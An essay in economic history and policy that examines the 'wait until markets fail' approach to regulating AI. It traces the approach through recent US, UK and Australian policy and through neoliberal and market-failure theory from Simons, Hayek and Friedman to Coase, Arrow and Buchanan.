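# Market failure, wait-and-see and the neoliberal tradition in governing transformative technologies

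## What it means to wait until markets fail

A government that wants to regulate a new technology can set rules before anyone knows how people will use it, or let firms sell it and legislate once harm appears. Many governments lean towards waiting, on the economic reasoning that markets usually allocate resources well, so the state should step in only where a market fails. This reasoning has roots in neoliberalism, a disputed and often pejorative name for a body of thought, organised from 1938 on, according to which the state should secure competitive markets and otherwise limit itself. Timing matters most for transformative technologies, which can spread across most of an economy and change its rate of growth, and the current candidate is artificial intelligence (AI).

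In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted by Brookings. Congress created no such agency. Two years later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before models are released would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", PJ Media (2026) reported, and preferred to rely on existing regulators and industry standards. A presidential order of June 2026 disclaims any licensing regime, as the Cato Institute (2026) notes, but the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the administration has in effect been running one.

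Australia has given the fullest reasoning for refusing to regulate AI early. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, argued in *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024) that governing the technology well "requires patience, to wait to see what uses actually develop". It reasoned that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that rules based on guesses about harm will miss many of the real harms, and may also discourage investment and give incumbents something to exploit. Ed Husic, then industry minister, wanted ten mandatory guardrails, including risk-management plans and third-party assessments, according to the news site Region (2025). The government dropped them in December 2025. It argued that existing law was sufficient, according to *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (Goldenfein, Parker and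 Weatherall, 2025).

In economic terms, opponents of licensing argue that no market failure has yet appeared. They are claiming both that existing law already covers most harms and that the remaining harms have not yet appeared, and the second claim is the one that needs a theory.

### Market failure and its four kinds

A market failure is a situation in which free exchange leaves room to make some people better off without making anyone worse off. A market that puts a whole trade out of work has not failed, on this definition, unless some other arrangement could have benefited everyone. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which has to justify its rules in these terms, defines a market failure as an allocation by the free market that "is not economically efficient" (EPA 2024). It lists five common causes, which become the standard four if the overuse of common resources is folded into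 the others.

The first is the externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. Factory smoke is the usual example. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) lists several from AI. Recommendation systems may polarise opinion, a harm to society that their suppliers do not bear, and a future system with general human-level abilities could endanger people who neither built nor bought it.

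Not every loss to a bystander counts as a market failure. An illustrator who loses clients to an image generator suffers a real loss, but it comes through prices, and customers gain from the same change. The EPA excludes such effects from its definition. The British list nonetheless includes widening inequality through the labour market, much of which the American definition would treat as a matter of fairness. Under the American definition, anyone who wants to regulate AI because of its effect on jobs therefore needs to identify another market failure or give a different kind of reason.

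A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who have not paid. One example is a published method for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models. Every developer can use it, so each has a reason to let a rival fund the work. Data has the first of these features, since any number of firms can use the same records. The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) concludes that firms may share too little data for that reason, and too much where the data are personal and the loss of privacy falls on someone else.

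Unequal information means one side of a trade knows something the other needs to know. An employer may be unable to tell that the recruitment software it buys is biased against some applicants. The British assessment cites a survey of 6,000 consumers in six countries in which 34% said they had used AI, while their other answers showed that 84% had. Developers also know things that regulators need to know, which is a problem for any proposal to wait for evidence, because developers hold much of that evidence.

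Market power is a firm's ability to charge more, or offer less, than competition would allow. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that relatively few providers would be able to build the most advanced models, and he saw an advantage in having fewer firms to watch, VentureBeat reported. In markets that use AI, the OECD (2025) finds that the technology may lower barriers to entry, but it also sees risks in access to data and models.

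### An externality in numbers

Suppose a service is worth 12 to its buyer and costs 10 to produce, and each sale does 5 of harm to other people. At any price between 10 and 12 both buyer and seller gain, and their gains add up to 2, so they trade. Counting everyone, the sale loses 3:

12 − 10 − 5 = −3

Neither party has made a mistake. The 5 simply never appears in their accounts.

A tax of 5 on each sale adds the cost to third parties to the seller's own cost of 10, so the seller now needs 15 to break even. The buyer will pay no more than 12, so the sale does not happen. Unlike a ban, the tax would not stop a sale to a second buyer who valued the service at 16. That sale should go ahead because it leaves a gain of 1 after subtracting the seller's cost and the cost to third parties (16 − 10 − 5).

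Government may not be necessary. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties can sometimes solve the problem by bargaining. The victims would pay up to 5 to prevent the first sale, and the buyer and seller would give it up for anything above 2, so a payment of 3 would leave them all better off. According to the EPA, this requires clear property rights, known damages and low negotiating costs, all of which are more likely when few people are involved. If the harm of 5 is spread across a million strangers, or appears ten years later in another country, nobody will bargain.

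Intervention also has costs. If the state spends 4 to prevent the sale and saves only 3, the intervention causes a net loss. Economists call losses caused by public intervention "government failure."

### What justifies acting, and when it may begin

Now suppose that nobody has sold the service yet and that the harm of 5 is no longer certain but has probability *p*. The expected value of a sale is then 2 − 5*p*, which is negative when *p* is above 0.4. An official who thinks *p* is one half expects a net loss of 0.5 on each sale, and so has a market-failure case for intervening before anyone is harmed.

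Whether to intervene at once is a separate question, which depends on whether a few early sales would reveal *p* with little loss and whether anyone could undo the damage afterwards. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value", and it can favor either intervening at once or waiting.

The market-failure test requires an identified market failure, predicted or observed, to justify intervention. Wait-and-see allows government to act only after someone has observed the harm or the failure.

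The British assessment of 2023 shows that a government can identify market failures and still choose not to impose binding rules on businesses. It found unequal information, misaligned incentives and externalities in the AI market, and concluded that competition would leave suppliers too little reason to test their systems properly. Yet its preferred option gave existing regulators a duty to have regard to a set of principles and placed no new mandatory obligations on businesses. The rejected alternative, a central regulator with binding requirements, had an estimated net cost of £7.5 billion over ten years, against £351 million for the preferred option. These figures should be read with caution because the only benefit given a monetary value was extra demand for AI from a more trusting public. The assessment did not put a figure on the reduction in harm, which was the purpose of regulating.

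Different answers on justification and timing produce four positions.

| Position | Reason for acting | When action may begin | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on predicted failure | A market failure inferred from incentives, tests or experience elsewhere | Before harm | Britain's 2023 advice to build regulatory capacity for future general AI |
| Act only on observed failure | A market failure that has shown itself in practice | After harm | US passenger-safety rules for private spaceflight |
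| Act early for other reasons | Rights, fairness or another public purpose | Before harm | EU ban on social scoring |
| Do not act even on observed failure | None, because intervention would probably do worse | Perhaps never | A tax that spends 4 to save 3 |

The spaceflight example comes from *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, one of the better defences of waiting, which the International Center for Law & Economics submitted to the White House science office. The Center argues that regulation should correct "demonstrated market failures". Its model is a 2004 US law that, by its account, barred safety regulation of commercial human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Operators had to warn passengers in writing and obtain their informed consent, while the Federal Aviation Administration gained experience from real flights. The Center credits this restraint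 with helping a new industry grow.

But the waiting applied only to the safety of the people on board. The aviation regulator kept its power to license launches and enforce safety standards for the general public. On the EPA's account, a passenger who knowingly accepts a risk is not the victim of an externality, but someone living under the flight path is. The precedent therefore supports waiting much more strongly where the people at risk have accepted that risk than where strangers bear the harm.

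People who want to regulate early for reasons other than efficiency do not need to calculate costs and benefits. The EPA itself recognises fairness and civil rights as grounds for regulation. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) describes how the EU's AI Act aimed to protect fundamental rights, among other goals, from the drafting stage. The draft prohibited unjustified social scoring by public authorities outright, and a supporter can defend that ban without showing that social scoring is inefficient.

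Most economists accept a mild version of the last row. The EPA wants evidence that intervention would improve welfare and that the problem will persist, since innovation may solve it first. According to a Brookings chapter (2016), theory can suggest the best policy, but only empirical evidence can show how an actual policy affected welfare. The stronger version holds that governments will usually fail this test. An essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) comes close to this view on licensing. The essay accepts that Mythos, a powerful model developed by Anthropic, posed clear risks, but objects that licences reduce competition and that Anthropic found and addressed the problem without a mandate.

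### Instruments that work before harm and after it

Ex ante instruments, such as licences, product standards and compulsory testing, apply before harm occurs. Ex post instruments, chiefly liability and enforcement, apply afterwards. The Productivity Commission uses cars as an example. Manufacturers must meet standards before they sell a car, and drivers must hold a licence before they drive it. Product recalls, liability and criminal law deal with what goes wrong later.

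Ex post instruments still influence behaviour in advance. If a court will make the seller in the numerical example pay for the 5 of harm, the seller's cost is again 15 and the sale again does not happen. Much of the attraction is that no official has to estimate anything beforehand. This fails if the victims cannot trace the harm to the seller, or if the seller cannot pay. The Commission accordingly suggests that existing negligence and consumer law may be adequate where harms are "reversible and compensable", a condition that a death does not meet, whatever damages are paid.

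The timing of a law's enactment is separate from whether the law applies before or after harm occurs. A legislature can enact a liability rule before the first sale, or a licensing rule after the hundredth accident. Kretschmer and colleagues describe "Technology first, then regulation" as the received wisdom of Western policy, with nuclear technology and human cloning among the exceptions. They wanted liability, an ex post instrument, to be the main mechanism for AI, but they wanted legislators to design it in 2023 rather than postpone the decision. The Productivity Commission did advise postponement on AI and copyright. According to the law firm Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*, it recommended monitoring the matter for three years and then seeing whether the problems had resolved themselves.

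The Commission's approach to AI in general is less strict about waiting than its call for patience suggests. It expects a mix of ex ante and ex post rules, as with cars. Its first step is to look at how people use AI now or are likely to use it in the immediate future, so it allows short-range prediction.

### Why the two questions run together

Part of the trouble is that "failure" suggests an event, like the failure of a bridge, while in economics it describes an arrangement of incentives. An analyst can often recognise that arrangement before it has hurt anyone. In the example, the 5 was already missing from the accounts on the first day.

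The official US tests for regulation add to the confusion because they require evidence, but they don't require that the damage has already happened. Under Executive Order 12866, which has governed US rulemaking since 1993, agencies should regulate only where the law requires it or a compelling need exists, "such as material failures of private markets". Under the guidelines for applying the order, officials consider whether the problem is "a significant market failure", according to the Cato Institute. The EPA, working under the same order, has its analysts consider how a problem will change over time without a new rule.

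The first step in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots*, a framework for AI policy from a free-market think tank, is also to demonstrate that a problem exists. The framework warns that "Mere assertions about market failure do not suffice". This is a fair complaint about the vaguer licensing proposals of 2023. It becomes wait-and-see only if one also assumes that past harm is the only evidence that counts. A laboratory test of a dangerous capability and an accident in another country are also evidence, though neither may be strong enough to justify a costly rule.

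An economist can therefore fully accept the market-failure test and still reject waiting, if they believe that the failure is foreseeable and that delay would do more harm than the knowledge gained is worth. Someone who cares about rights but not efficiency can also prefer to wait.

Which of them is right about a given technology depends partly on theory, including whether the first neoliberals actually asked the state to wait, what later economists established about the failures of markets and of governments, and when uncertainty favours holding back or moving first. It also depends on facts, such as how the test entered government practice, what happened when governments waited or acted early, and whether AI leaves enough time after the first clear evidence of harm for a rule to prevent it. If AI does not leave enough time, the remaining questions are what should replace waiting and whether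 neoliberalism was ever the reason for it.

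## The first neoliberals and the role they gave the state, 1938 to 1962

The first neoliberals wanted the state to pass new laws to keep markets competitive, rather than wait. They thought earlier governments had stood by while cartels and monopolies formed. Their writings also contain a reason to wait, but it has two separate sources, the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of what a government cannot know and a change of mind in Chicago about whether monopolies last.

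### Against planning and against laissez-faire

In August 1938 the French philosopher Louis Rougier brought 26 intellectuals to Paris to discuss *The Good Society*, a book by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. Liberalism had been losing ground to socialism and economic planning for two decades, and the participants wanted to know why. The proceedings, which Reinhoudt and Audier (2018) translated in *The Walter Lippmann Colloquium*, include a session on whether liberalism's decline had internal causes.

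The first neoliberals disagreed about how active the state should be. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises and his French colleague Jacques Rueff held to strict laissez-faire. Lippmann and Alexander Rüstow, the German sociologist usually credited with coining the word "neoliberalism", wanted the state to do more. Under Lippmann's agenda, prices would still guide production, but the state could also fund social insurance, education and scientific research. The group set up a research centre, which achieved little once war broke out.

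Henry Simons, an economist at the University of Chicago, had reached a similar position four years earlier in his pamphlet *A Positive Program for Laissez Faire*. Simons thought it misleading to describe laissez-faire as doing nothing. In his view, the state had to maintain the conditions for competition so that it would never have to set prices itself. Early action on the legal framework would therefore make later intervention unnecessary, which is nearly the opposite of wait-and-see.

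Simons called monopoly "the great enemy of democracy", as Robert Van Horn (2011) recounts in *Chicago's Shifting Attitude Toward Concentrations of Business Power*. He wanted to dismantle the largest corporations, limit how much property any company could own and overhaul the patent system. He even proposed nationalising industries in which competition could not work. He privately admitted that this proposal was a "low, debating trick", though he did fear the alternative, private monopoly under government regulation.

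In Germany the economist Walter Eucken and two lawyers, Franz Böhm and Hans Großmann-Doerth, founded the school later known as ordoliberalism. They held that every economy has an "economic constitution", the body of law within which firms compete, and that a good one does not develop on its own. Eucken missed the Paris meeting because the Nazi government would not let him leave Germany. After the war he opened *The Competitive Order and Its Implementation* (English translation, 2006) by asking how to give industrial economies "a functioning and humane order". Ordoliberalism supplied much of the theory behind West Germany's social market economy.

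Hayek brought these groups together in April 1947 at Mont Pèlerin, Switzerland, where they founded the Mont Pelerin Society. He devoted the opening session to the choice between "free enterprise" and "competitive order", and spoke first, in favor of competitive order. In that paper, which he reprinted in *Individualism and Economic Order*, he accused many nineteenth-century liberals of a fatal tactical mistake. He wrote that they had given the impression that political wisdom meant getting rid of state activity, and had neglected the question of how the state should use the powers that everybody granted it.

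Several of Hayek's examples concern technology and its side effects. Lawyers had extended property rules made for physical objects to inventions, which he thought had done a great deal to foster monopoly. He wanted to examine whether a patent was the best reward for the risks of research. He thought the assumption that an owner's use of property affects only the owner "breaks down" for urban land. He also thought government had to provide sanitation because nobody could confine its benefits to those who paid.

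These are externalities and public goods under other names. Hayek also wrote that the state should supplement competition "where, and only where, it cannot be made effective", which is close to the market-failure test. But he inferred the failure from the nature of the service, so the state did not have to wait for an epidemic before building sewers.

### The competitive order in Friedman's essay of 1951

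Milton Friedman's *Neo-Liberalism and its Prospects* (1951), a short essay for the Norwegian magazine *Farmand*, is the clearest statement of the programme. Friedman, a Chicago economist and an admirer of Simons, conceded that collectivists had meant well. He partly blamed their success on a "basic error" in nineteenth-century individualism, which had given the state almost nothing to do beyond keeping order and enforcing contracts. These individualists had underestimated how far private people could combine to take away the freedom of others, and had overlooked tasks that the price system cannot perform but needs done in order to work well.

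Friedman proposed the competitive order in place of laissez-faire. A shopper who is overcharged by one producer can go to another, a worker can leave a mean employer, and a firm can look for other customers. Competition therefore protects citizens from one another, while a private market protects them from the state. Friedman did not expect this arrangement to maintain itself, so he gave government four tasks.

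The state was to police the system and keep every trade open to newcomers. It was to prevent monopoly by outlawing agreements in restraint of trade and by making it hard for a firm to exclude rivals except with a better or cheaper product. It was to provide stable money by ending private banks' power to create it and tying the quantity of money to definite rules. It was also to relieve distress with as little interference in markets as possible. Friedman would subsidise poor farmers but not farmers as such, and he preferred a minimum income to a minimum wage.

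Friedman cared most that the state could carry out all of these tasks through "general rules applying to all". A firm would know before it began operating what the law forbade. Enforcement still had to follow events, since the state could prosecute only cartels that had formed and relieve only people already in distress. But the legislature was not to wait and see whether cartels did harm before prohibiting them. Friedman's evidence was the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, which he considered, despite decades of weak enforcement, a major reason why the United States had far more competition than Europe.

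This programme does not support licensing AI developers. Friedman's first task requires "the avoidance of state regulation of entry", and a licence regulates entry. But the objection is to licensing itself, so it applies equally whether a licence is enacted before or after an accident.

Friedman did not expect quick results. He took from the English jurist A. V. Dicey the idea that legislation follows opinion after twenty years or more, because people legislate on the philosophy of their youth. By the time the main wave of American deregulation began in the late 1970s, its supporters had absorbed ideas somewhat different from those of 1951.

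### Hayek on what a planner cannot know

Hayek's case against planning includes a reason for waiting that the competitive-order programme lacks. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) imagined a planner who knows everyone's preferences, all the available resources and every way of using them. Such a planner could find the best use of resources by logic alone. Hayek argued that no such planner can exist, because the knowledge is scattered among millions of people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces.

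Much of the knowledge that economic decisions require is held by people who are not experts. A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a manager knows which machine is standing idle. This knowledge goes out of date quickly and is lost in statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be decisive. Since economic problems arise from change, Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with "the man on the spot", who sees the change first.

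That person still needs to know what is happening elsewhere, and prices supply the information. Hayek's example was tin. Suppose tin costs 80 a tonne and two manufacturers buy it, one of whom earns 90 from each tonne and the other 130. A mine floods on another continent and the price rises to 100. The first manufacturer switches to another metal and the second keeps buying tin. The remaining tin therefore goes where it is worth most, even if neither manufacturer has heard of the mine.

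The example also shows a limit to what prices convey. If the mine had been poisoning a river all along, the price of tin would not have reflected this externality, because nobody in the tin trade was paying for the damage.

Hayek also conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. He objected only that such knowledge is a small part of the knowledge an economy uses. Whether a chemical causes cancer is a scientific question, so his 1945 argument is much stronger against a ministry that wants to allocate tin among factories than against one that wants to test a chemical for toxicity.

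### Discovery as a reason to wait

The 1945 article is mostly about knowledge that somebody already has. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, points to a second claim of Hayek's, that competition also creates knowledge. Hayek developed this claim in a 1968 lecture at Kiel, which appeared in English as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He observed that nobody would hold a race if everyone knew beforehand who would win. Competition makes sense only where its results are unpredictable, and it works partly by disappointing some people's expectations.

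Hayek argued that competition was needed to discover facts such as which things are goods and how much they are worth, whereas economists usually start from a given stock of scarce goods. People could not simply report those facts to an agency, because much of their knowledge was an ability to spot opportunities, which they could use only once they had seen from prices where to look.

This argument can easily lead to wait-and-see. A regulator who decides in advance which uses of a new technology to allow has to rely on what people know before trying it. If the regulator forbids a use that would have proved valuable, nobody tries it, so nobody finds out that the rule was a mistake. A harmful product that reaches the market at least produces evidence of the harm. The Productivity Commission reasoned similarly when it advised Australia to wait and see what uses of AI develop, whether or not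 it had Hayek in mind.

The competitive-order programme gives no such reason. A legislature can ban price-fixing without forecasting what firms will invent. Hayek could therefore call for drastic patent reform in 1947 and still deny that any authority could know enough to run an industry. His argument is against choosing among products or uses before anyone has tried them.

How much waiting is justified depends on how much harm a failed trial can do. Suppose a new material has ten possible uses, one worth 100 and the rest worth nothing, and nobody knows which is the good one. Each trial costs 2. Trying all ten yields 100 − 20 = 80. If a regulator permits only three, chosen blindly, there is a 30% chance of including the good one, and the expected value is 30 − 6 = 24. Now suppose one of the ten does harm *h* to other people before anyone stops it. Trying all ten is then worth 80 − *h*, and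 trying three is worth 0.3 × (80 − *h*) on average. Trying all ten is better as long as *h* is below 80. Above 80, each additional trial makes the expected result worse, and the best policy is to allow none until somebody finds a safer way to tell the uses apart.

Hayek offered no estimate of *h*. Competition does not reliably reveal it either, because a firm profits from discovering what its customers want but has nothing to gain from learning that it has hurt a stranger, unless a court will make it pay.

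Hayek also admitted that nobody can test the theory in the cases that matter. If we do not know which facts are there to be found, we cannot measure how many of them competition has found. We can verify only that societies that rely on competition have done better than others, and he thought the history of civilisation emphatically confirmed this. That may well be true, but it compares whole economic systems. A market economy with safety standards for cars is still a market economy, so its government cannot use the comparison to decide whether to introduce those standards early or wait until many people have died.

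### Chicago changes its mind about monopoly

Meanwhile the part of the programme that most clearly required early action was losing its supporters in Chicago. At Mont Pèlerin in 1947 Aaron Director, an economist at the university's law school and Simons's closest friend, still argued much as Simons had. According to Van Horn, Director called for limits on the size of corporations, a ban on harmful mergers and much shorter patents. He was also leading the Free Market Study, a research project that Hayek had found the money for and that included Friedman. In an early meeting Friedman proposed that company directors should own more of their companies, partly to make mergers harder.

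By 1950 Director had changed his view. Reviewing a book on trade unions, he wrote that the "corroding influence of competition" tended to destroy monopoly in all its forms. A year later he argued that competition could control even very large corporations. The project that followed the Free Market Study went further. In 1954 one of its members, the lawyer Robert Bork, argued that mergers between a firm and its suppliers or distributors added nothing to monopoly power. In 1956 Director and his colleague Edward Levi doubted that firms could extend a monopoly through practices such as tying, where a customer who wants one product must also buy another.

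Director's new position is partly explained by the evidence of Warren Nutter, whose dissertation he and Friedman helped to supervise. Nutter measured the extent of business monopoly in the United States and found no significant increase since 1900. This finding seriously weakened the socialist argument that monopoly was bound to spread and that the state might as well take it over. It gave weaker support to Director's position, because the Sherman Act was in force for the whole of Nutter's period, and in 1951 Friedman was still giving that law much of the credit for American competition. Monopoly could have stayed level because competition wears it down unaided or because the law was holding it back.

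Van Horn attributes the change mainly to politics. The Chicago economists wanted a liberalism sturdy enough to resist both collectivism and the growing regulation of business, and relying on the state to break up companies fit poorly with that aim. Hayek had never been as alarmed by monopoly as Simons. In another essay in *Individualism and Economic Order*, he wrote that a monopoly based on superior efficiency does little harm, as long as it disappears once somebody more efficient comes along.

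Simons thought a monopoly left alone would grow until it threatened the state, so every year of delay made the problem worse. The new view was that competition wears monopolies down. If that is right, delay does little harm and may solve the problem without intervention. Anyone who proposes to wait on a technology's market failures is making a similar assumption, which can hold for monopoly and fail for pollution, because competition does not wear pollution down.

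*History and Turning the Antitrust Page* (2021) argues that the Chicago School was less decisive in changing antitrust policy than critics of today's antitrust law suppose. These critics often say the Chicago economists ended a golden age of enforcement, but according to the paper, enforcement in the mid-twentieth century was uneven and large corporations had considerable market power even then.

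### Neighborhood effects and Friedman's balance sheet

By the time of *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman (1962) had become less enthusiastic about the tasks of the state. He still wanted government to make and enforce the rules of the game, and he still recognised two kinds of case in which voluntary exchange breaks down: monopoly and what he called "neighborhood effects" (externalities).

Friedman applied the idea only where nobody could feasibly charge for the effect or compensate for it. A city may reasonably provide a park, because the park benefits the owners of the surrounding houses and everybody who walks past, and nobody could collect a fee from all of them. Yellowstone has few entrances and its visitors stay for days, so a private owner could charge at the gate. Friedman therefore saw no case for a national park there.

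Friedman then applied the concept to government. Neighborhood effects "cut both ways", because officials also have difficulty identifying and measuring harm to third parties. They will overcharge some people and fail to compensate others, which creates new neighborhood effects. Every intervention also reduces freedom a little. Friedman therefore asked for a balance sheet in each case that always counted the threat to freedom as a liability.

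In the earlier example of an externality, a sale that harms other people causes a net loss of 3. Suppose that preventing the sale costs the state 1 and costs people the rule was not meant to affect another 1. Intervention still leaves a gain of 1. Friedman would also deduct something for lost freedom, and if that deduction is more than 1, the state should allow the sale even though everybody agrees that the market has failed.

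He gave no way of measuring this last item, but he said it should weigh more heavily when government is already large, so a harm that justified a rule under a small state might no longer justify it once the state had grown. He thought this was an important reason why Simons, writing in 1934 when the state was small, had been willing to let it do things that a liberal of 1962 would not accept.

Friedman treated monopoly similarly. Where technical conditions allow only one efficient supplier, as he believed they did for local telephone service, the choice is between private monopoly, public monopoly and regulation. Simons had looked at American regulation and preferred public ownership, while Eucken had looked at the German state railways and preferred regulation. Friedman reluctantly chose private monopoly, "if tolerable", except for essential services where the monopolist's power was great.

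Friedman's reason was technological change. The United States had set up the Interstate Commerce Commission to protect the public from the railways. When lorries and aircraft ended the railways' monopoly, the commission stayed and began to protect the railways from the lorries. Friedman thought it "nearly certain" that transport would have become highly competitive without the commission, but this claim is counterfactual and he offered little support for it beyond the example itself. His underlying worry is more persuasive. A regulator can outlive the problem that justified it, and this may happen sooner when a technology changes faster.

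Friedman's balance sheet can include predicted harms as well as observed ones, so none of this requires government to wait for harm. But he also said that only the facts of the individual case could settle which neighborhood effects were worse, "and even then, only very approximately". With estimates that rough, an official will seldom overcome a standing presumption against intervention before the damage is visible. Meanwhile, Ronald Coase and Friedman's Chicago colleague George Stigler were giving the doubts about government a stronger theoretical basis.

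### Which of these is neoliberalism?

In 1951 Friedman named Simons as the American most closely associated with neoliberalism. Van Horn calls Simons a classical liberal and dates the start of Chicago neoliberalism to when Director abandoned Simons's views on monopoly. Friedman therefore used the word for the position before this change, while Van Horn uses it for the position after.

Other historians divide along similar lines. Angus Burgin, in *The Great Persuasion*, describes founders who were uneasy about unrestrained markets and a later generation, led by Friedman, that largely lost this unease. Daniel Stedman Jones, in *Masters of the Universe*, separates a moderate early phase from the more strongly free-market one that followed around 1950. *The Road from Mont Pèlerin*, edited by Philip Mirowski and Dieter Plehwe, puts more weight on continuity. It studies the society as an organised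 political project that always needed a strong state to build the markets it wanted, whatever its members said in public about small government. Quinn Slobodian's *Globalists* shifts attention from Chicago to Geneva, where neoliberals aimed to use international law and institutions to protect the world economy from national democracies.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since they follow different people, but they leave the word's meaning unclear. Reinhoudt and Audier complain of its "analytical ambiguity". Friedman stopped using it, and in a lecture with the same title as his book *Capitalism and Freedom* he remarked that it had become extremely difficult to find a convenient label for his principles.

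These thinkers differed widely on when to regulate. Simons would have broken up dominant firms before they could do further damage, while Director expected competition to deal with them. Hayek wanted to rewrite patent law in advance but leave the uses of an invention to trial and error. A government that waits for markets to fail can find support in Hayek's 1968 lecture or Director's position in 1951, but very little in the programme that Friedman called neoliberalism in 1951.

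## Economists dispute market failure and government failure, 1958 to 1979

In his 1962 balance sheet, Friedman compared the faults of governments with those of markets, without much theory of either. Other economists supplied the theory. By 1958 they had a general list of the ways markets fail. Over the next two decades their critics, many of them at Chicago and Virginia, argued that finding a problem on the list was a poor reason for government to act.

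### From Pigou's taxes to Bator's checklist

The Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou made the classic case for correcting externalities such as factory smoke. He concluded that "certain specific acts of interference" could raise national income, and Zerbe and McCurdy's *The Failure of Market Failure* (1999) treats this passage as the traditional approach. Corrective taxes like the tax of 5 in the earlier example of an externality are now named after him.

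Marciano and Medema (2015) point out in *Market Failure in Context* that externalities were a small part of Pigou's work. Before the Second World War, most economists who discussed the failings of markets meant those of the whole system, including unemployment and injustice. After the war, they asked more narrowly whether a particular market allocates resources efficiently.

Francis Bator, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought the term "market failure" into economics. *The Anatomy of Market Failure* (Bator, 1958) sorted the confusing, overlapping cases in the existing literature into three types. In the first, nobody can charge for the use of a resource, so people use it inefficiently. In the second, costs per unit fall as output grows, which can lead to monopoly. The third covers public goods. Unequal information became prominent as a source of market failure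 later, notably through George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars.

Bator judged markets against the best outcome that a mathematical model allowed. Market failure in his sense was therefore "a condition, rather than an economic phenomenon", as Marciano and Medema put it. The model did not include a real government with its own costs and motives. Several leading economists of the period nonetheless saw no alternative to state action where markets failed, and later textbooks included tables matching each kind of failure with a remedy.

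### Arrow on invention

Kenneth Arrow applied this reasoning to new technology in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). An invention is a piece of information, and Arrow gave three reasons why competitive markets will produce too little of it.

Research is risky, and inventors cannot insure themselves against failure, because an inventor with full insurance would have little reason to succeed. They also cannot collect most of the value they create. If tests show that a metal resists heat, another inventor may go on to test related metals, and no workable patent law would make that second inventor pay for the hint. Selling the information is difficult too, since a buyer cannot judge its value without seeing it and no longer needs to pay after seeing it. One firm's use of an invention leaves just as much of it for everyone else, so any price above the cost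 of passing it on excludes some people who would have benefited, and a patent rewards inventors only by allowing such a price.

Arrow also found that a protected monopolist has less reason to invent than an outsider selling to a competitive industry. If a monopolist earns 100 a year and a drastic cost-saving invention would raise this to 130, the monopolist gains 30 by inventing. An outsider who licensed the same invention to competing firms could collect the full 130 in royalties.

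Arrow's argument applies even more strongly to research into a technology's harms, which he did not discuss. A firm that pays for such research may be unable to sell the results, and may lose customers if it publishes them. Markets therefore tend to underproduce the evidence of harm that a wait-and-see government relies on.

Arrow concluded that, for the best allocation, the government "or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria" would have to finance research. He acknowledged that officials would struggle to decide how much to spend, that contracts that reimbursed costs would encourage waste, and that a colleague had argued that governments were biased against risky projects. He left these problems for further study.

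### Coase on harm that runs both ways

When a factory's smoke harmed its neighbours, economists who followed Pigou usually wanted to make the owner liable, tax the smoke or move the factory. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that these remedies often make matters worse, because they treat harm as something one party does to another. He reasoned that protecting the neighbours harms the factory and its customers, so the task is to find out which harm is greater.

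Coase's example was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Suppose a field yields a crop worth $12 and costs $10 to cultivate, a gain of $2, and the cattle eat $3 of the crop. If the rancher must pay for the damage, the farmer still makes $2 and has no reason to stop planting. But both are better off if the rancher pays the farmer, say, $2.50 to leave the field empty. The true cost of letting the cattle roam is then the farmer's lost $2 profit. A $3 tax would be more than that cost and might keep out cattle that were worth having.

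If bargaining cost nothing, the rancher's liability for crop damage would not affect the size of the herd. If a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops, a rancher who is liable pays $3 to keep it. A rancher who is not liable gives up the $3 that the farmer would have offered him to remove it. Keeping the steer costs the rancher $3 in both cases. George Stigler later named this result the Coase theorem.

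Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find one another, negotiate, write contracts and check that everyone keeps to them. When these transaction costs exceed the gain from a bargain, the harm continues, and the law affects what gets produced. Government can sometimes do better because it can order a factory to fit a filter. But government costs money to run, yields to political pressure, and applies general rules to cases they do not suit. Coase therefore added the option of doing nothing, which he thought would commonly be best.

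Coase thought regulation was particularly likely to help where smoke affected a large number of people. He believed that economists overestimated the benefits of regulation, but he wrote that this belief "does not tell us where the boundary line should be drawn". Drawing it, he argued, required detailed study of actual results. According to Marciano and Medema, many of his readers were much more interested in the imaginary world of costless bargains than in his call to compare institutions.

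### Self-interested voters and ideal governments

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked what would happen if people were as self-interested in politics as economists assumed they were in markets. In one example, 100 farmers vote on whether to repair local roads at common expense. Suppose the repairs cost each farmer 1, and are worth 1.5 to each of 51 farmers and nothing to the other 49. If everyone votes rationally in their own interest, the repairs win a democratic majority of 51 to 49, and the community spends 100 to gain 76.5.

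Like people living downwind of a factory, the 49 in the minority bear part of the burden of a decision others made. Majority rule can therefore create externalities as well as correct them. Requiring everyone's consent would prevent this, but reaching agreement would take too long, so Buchanan and Tullock looked for the voting rule that minimized the combined total of losses imposed on others and effort spent reaching agreement. Their argument undermines the assumption that officials and voters will carry out an economist's correction simply because it is efficient, but it does not show that governments do worse than markets.

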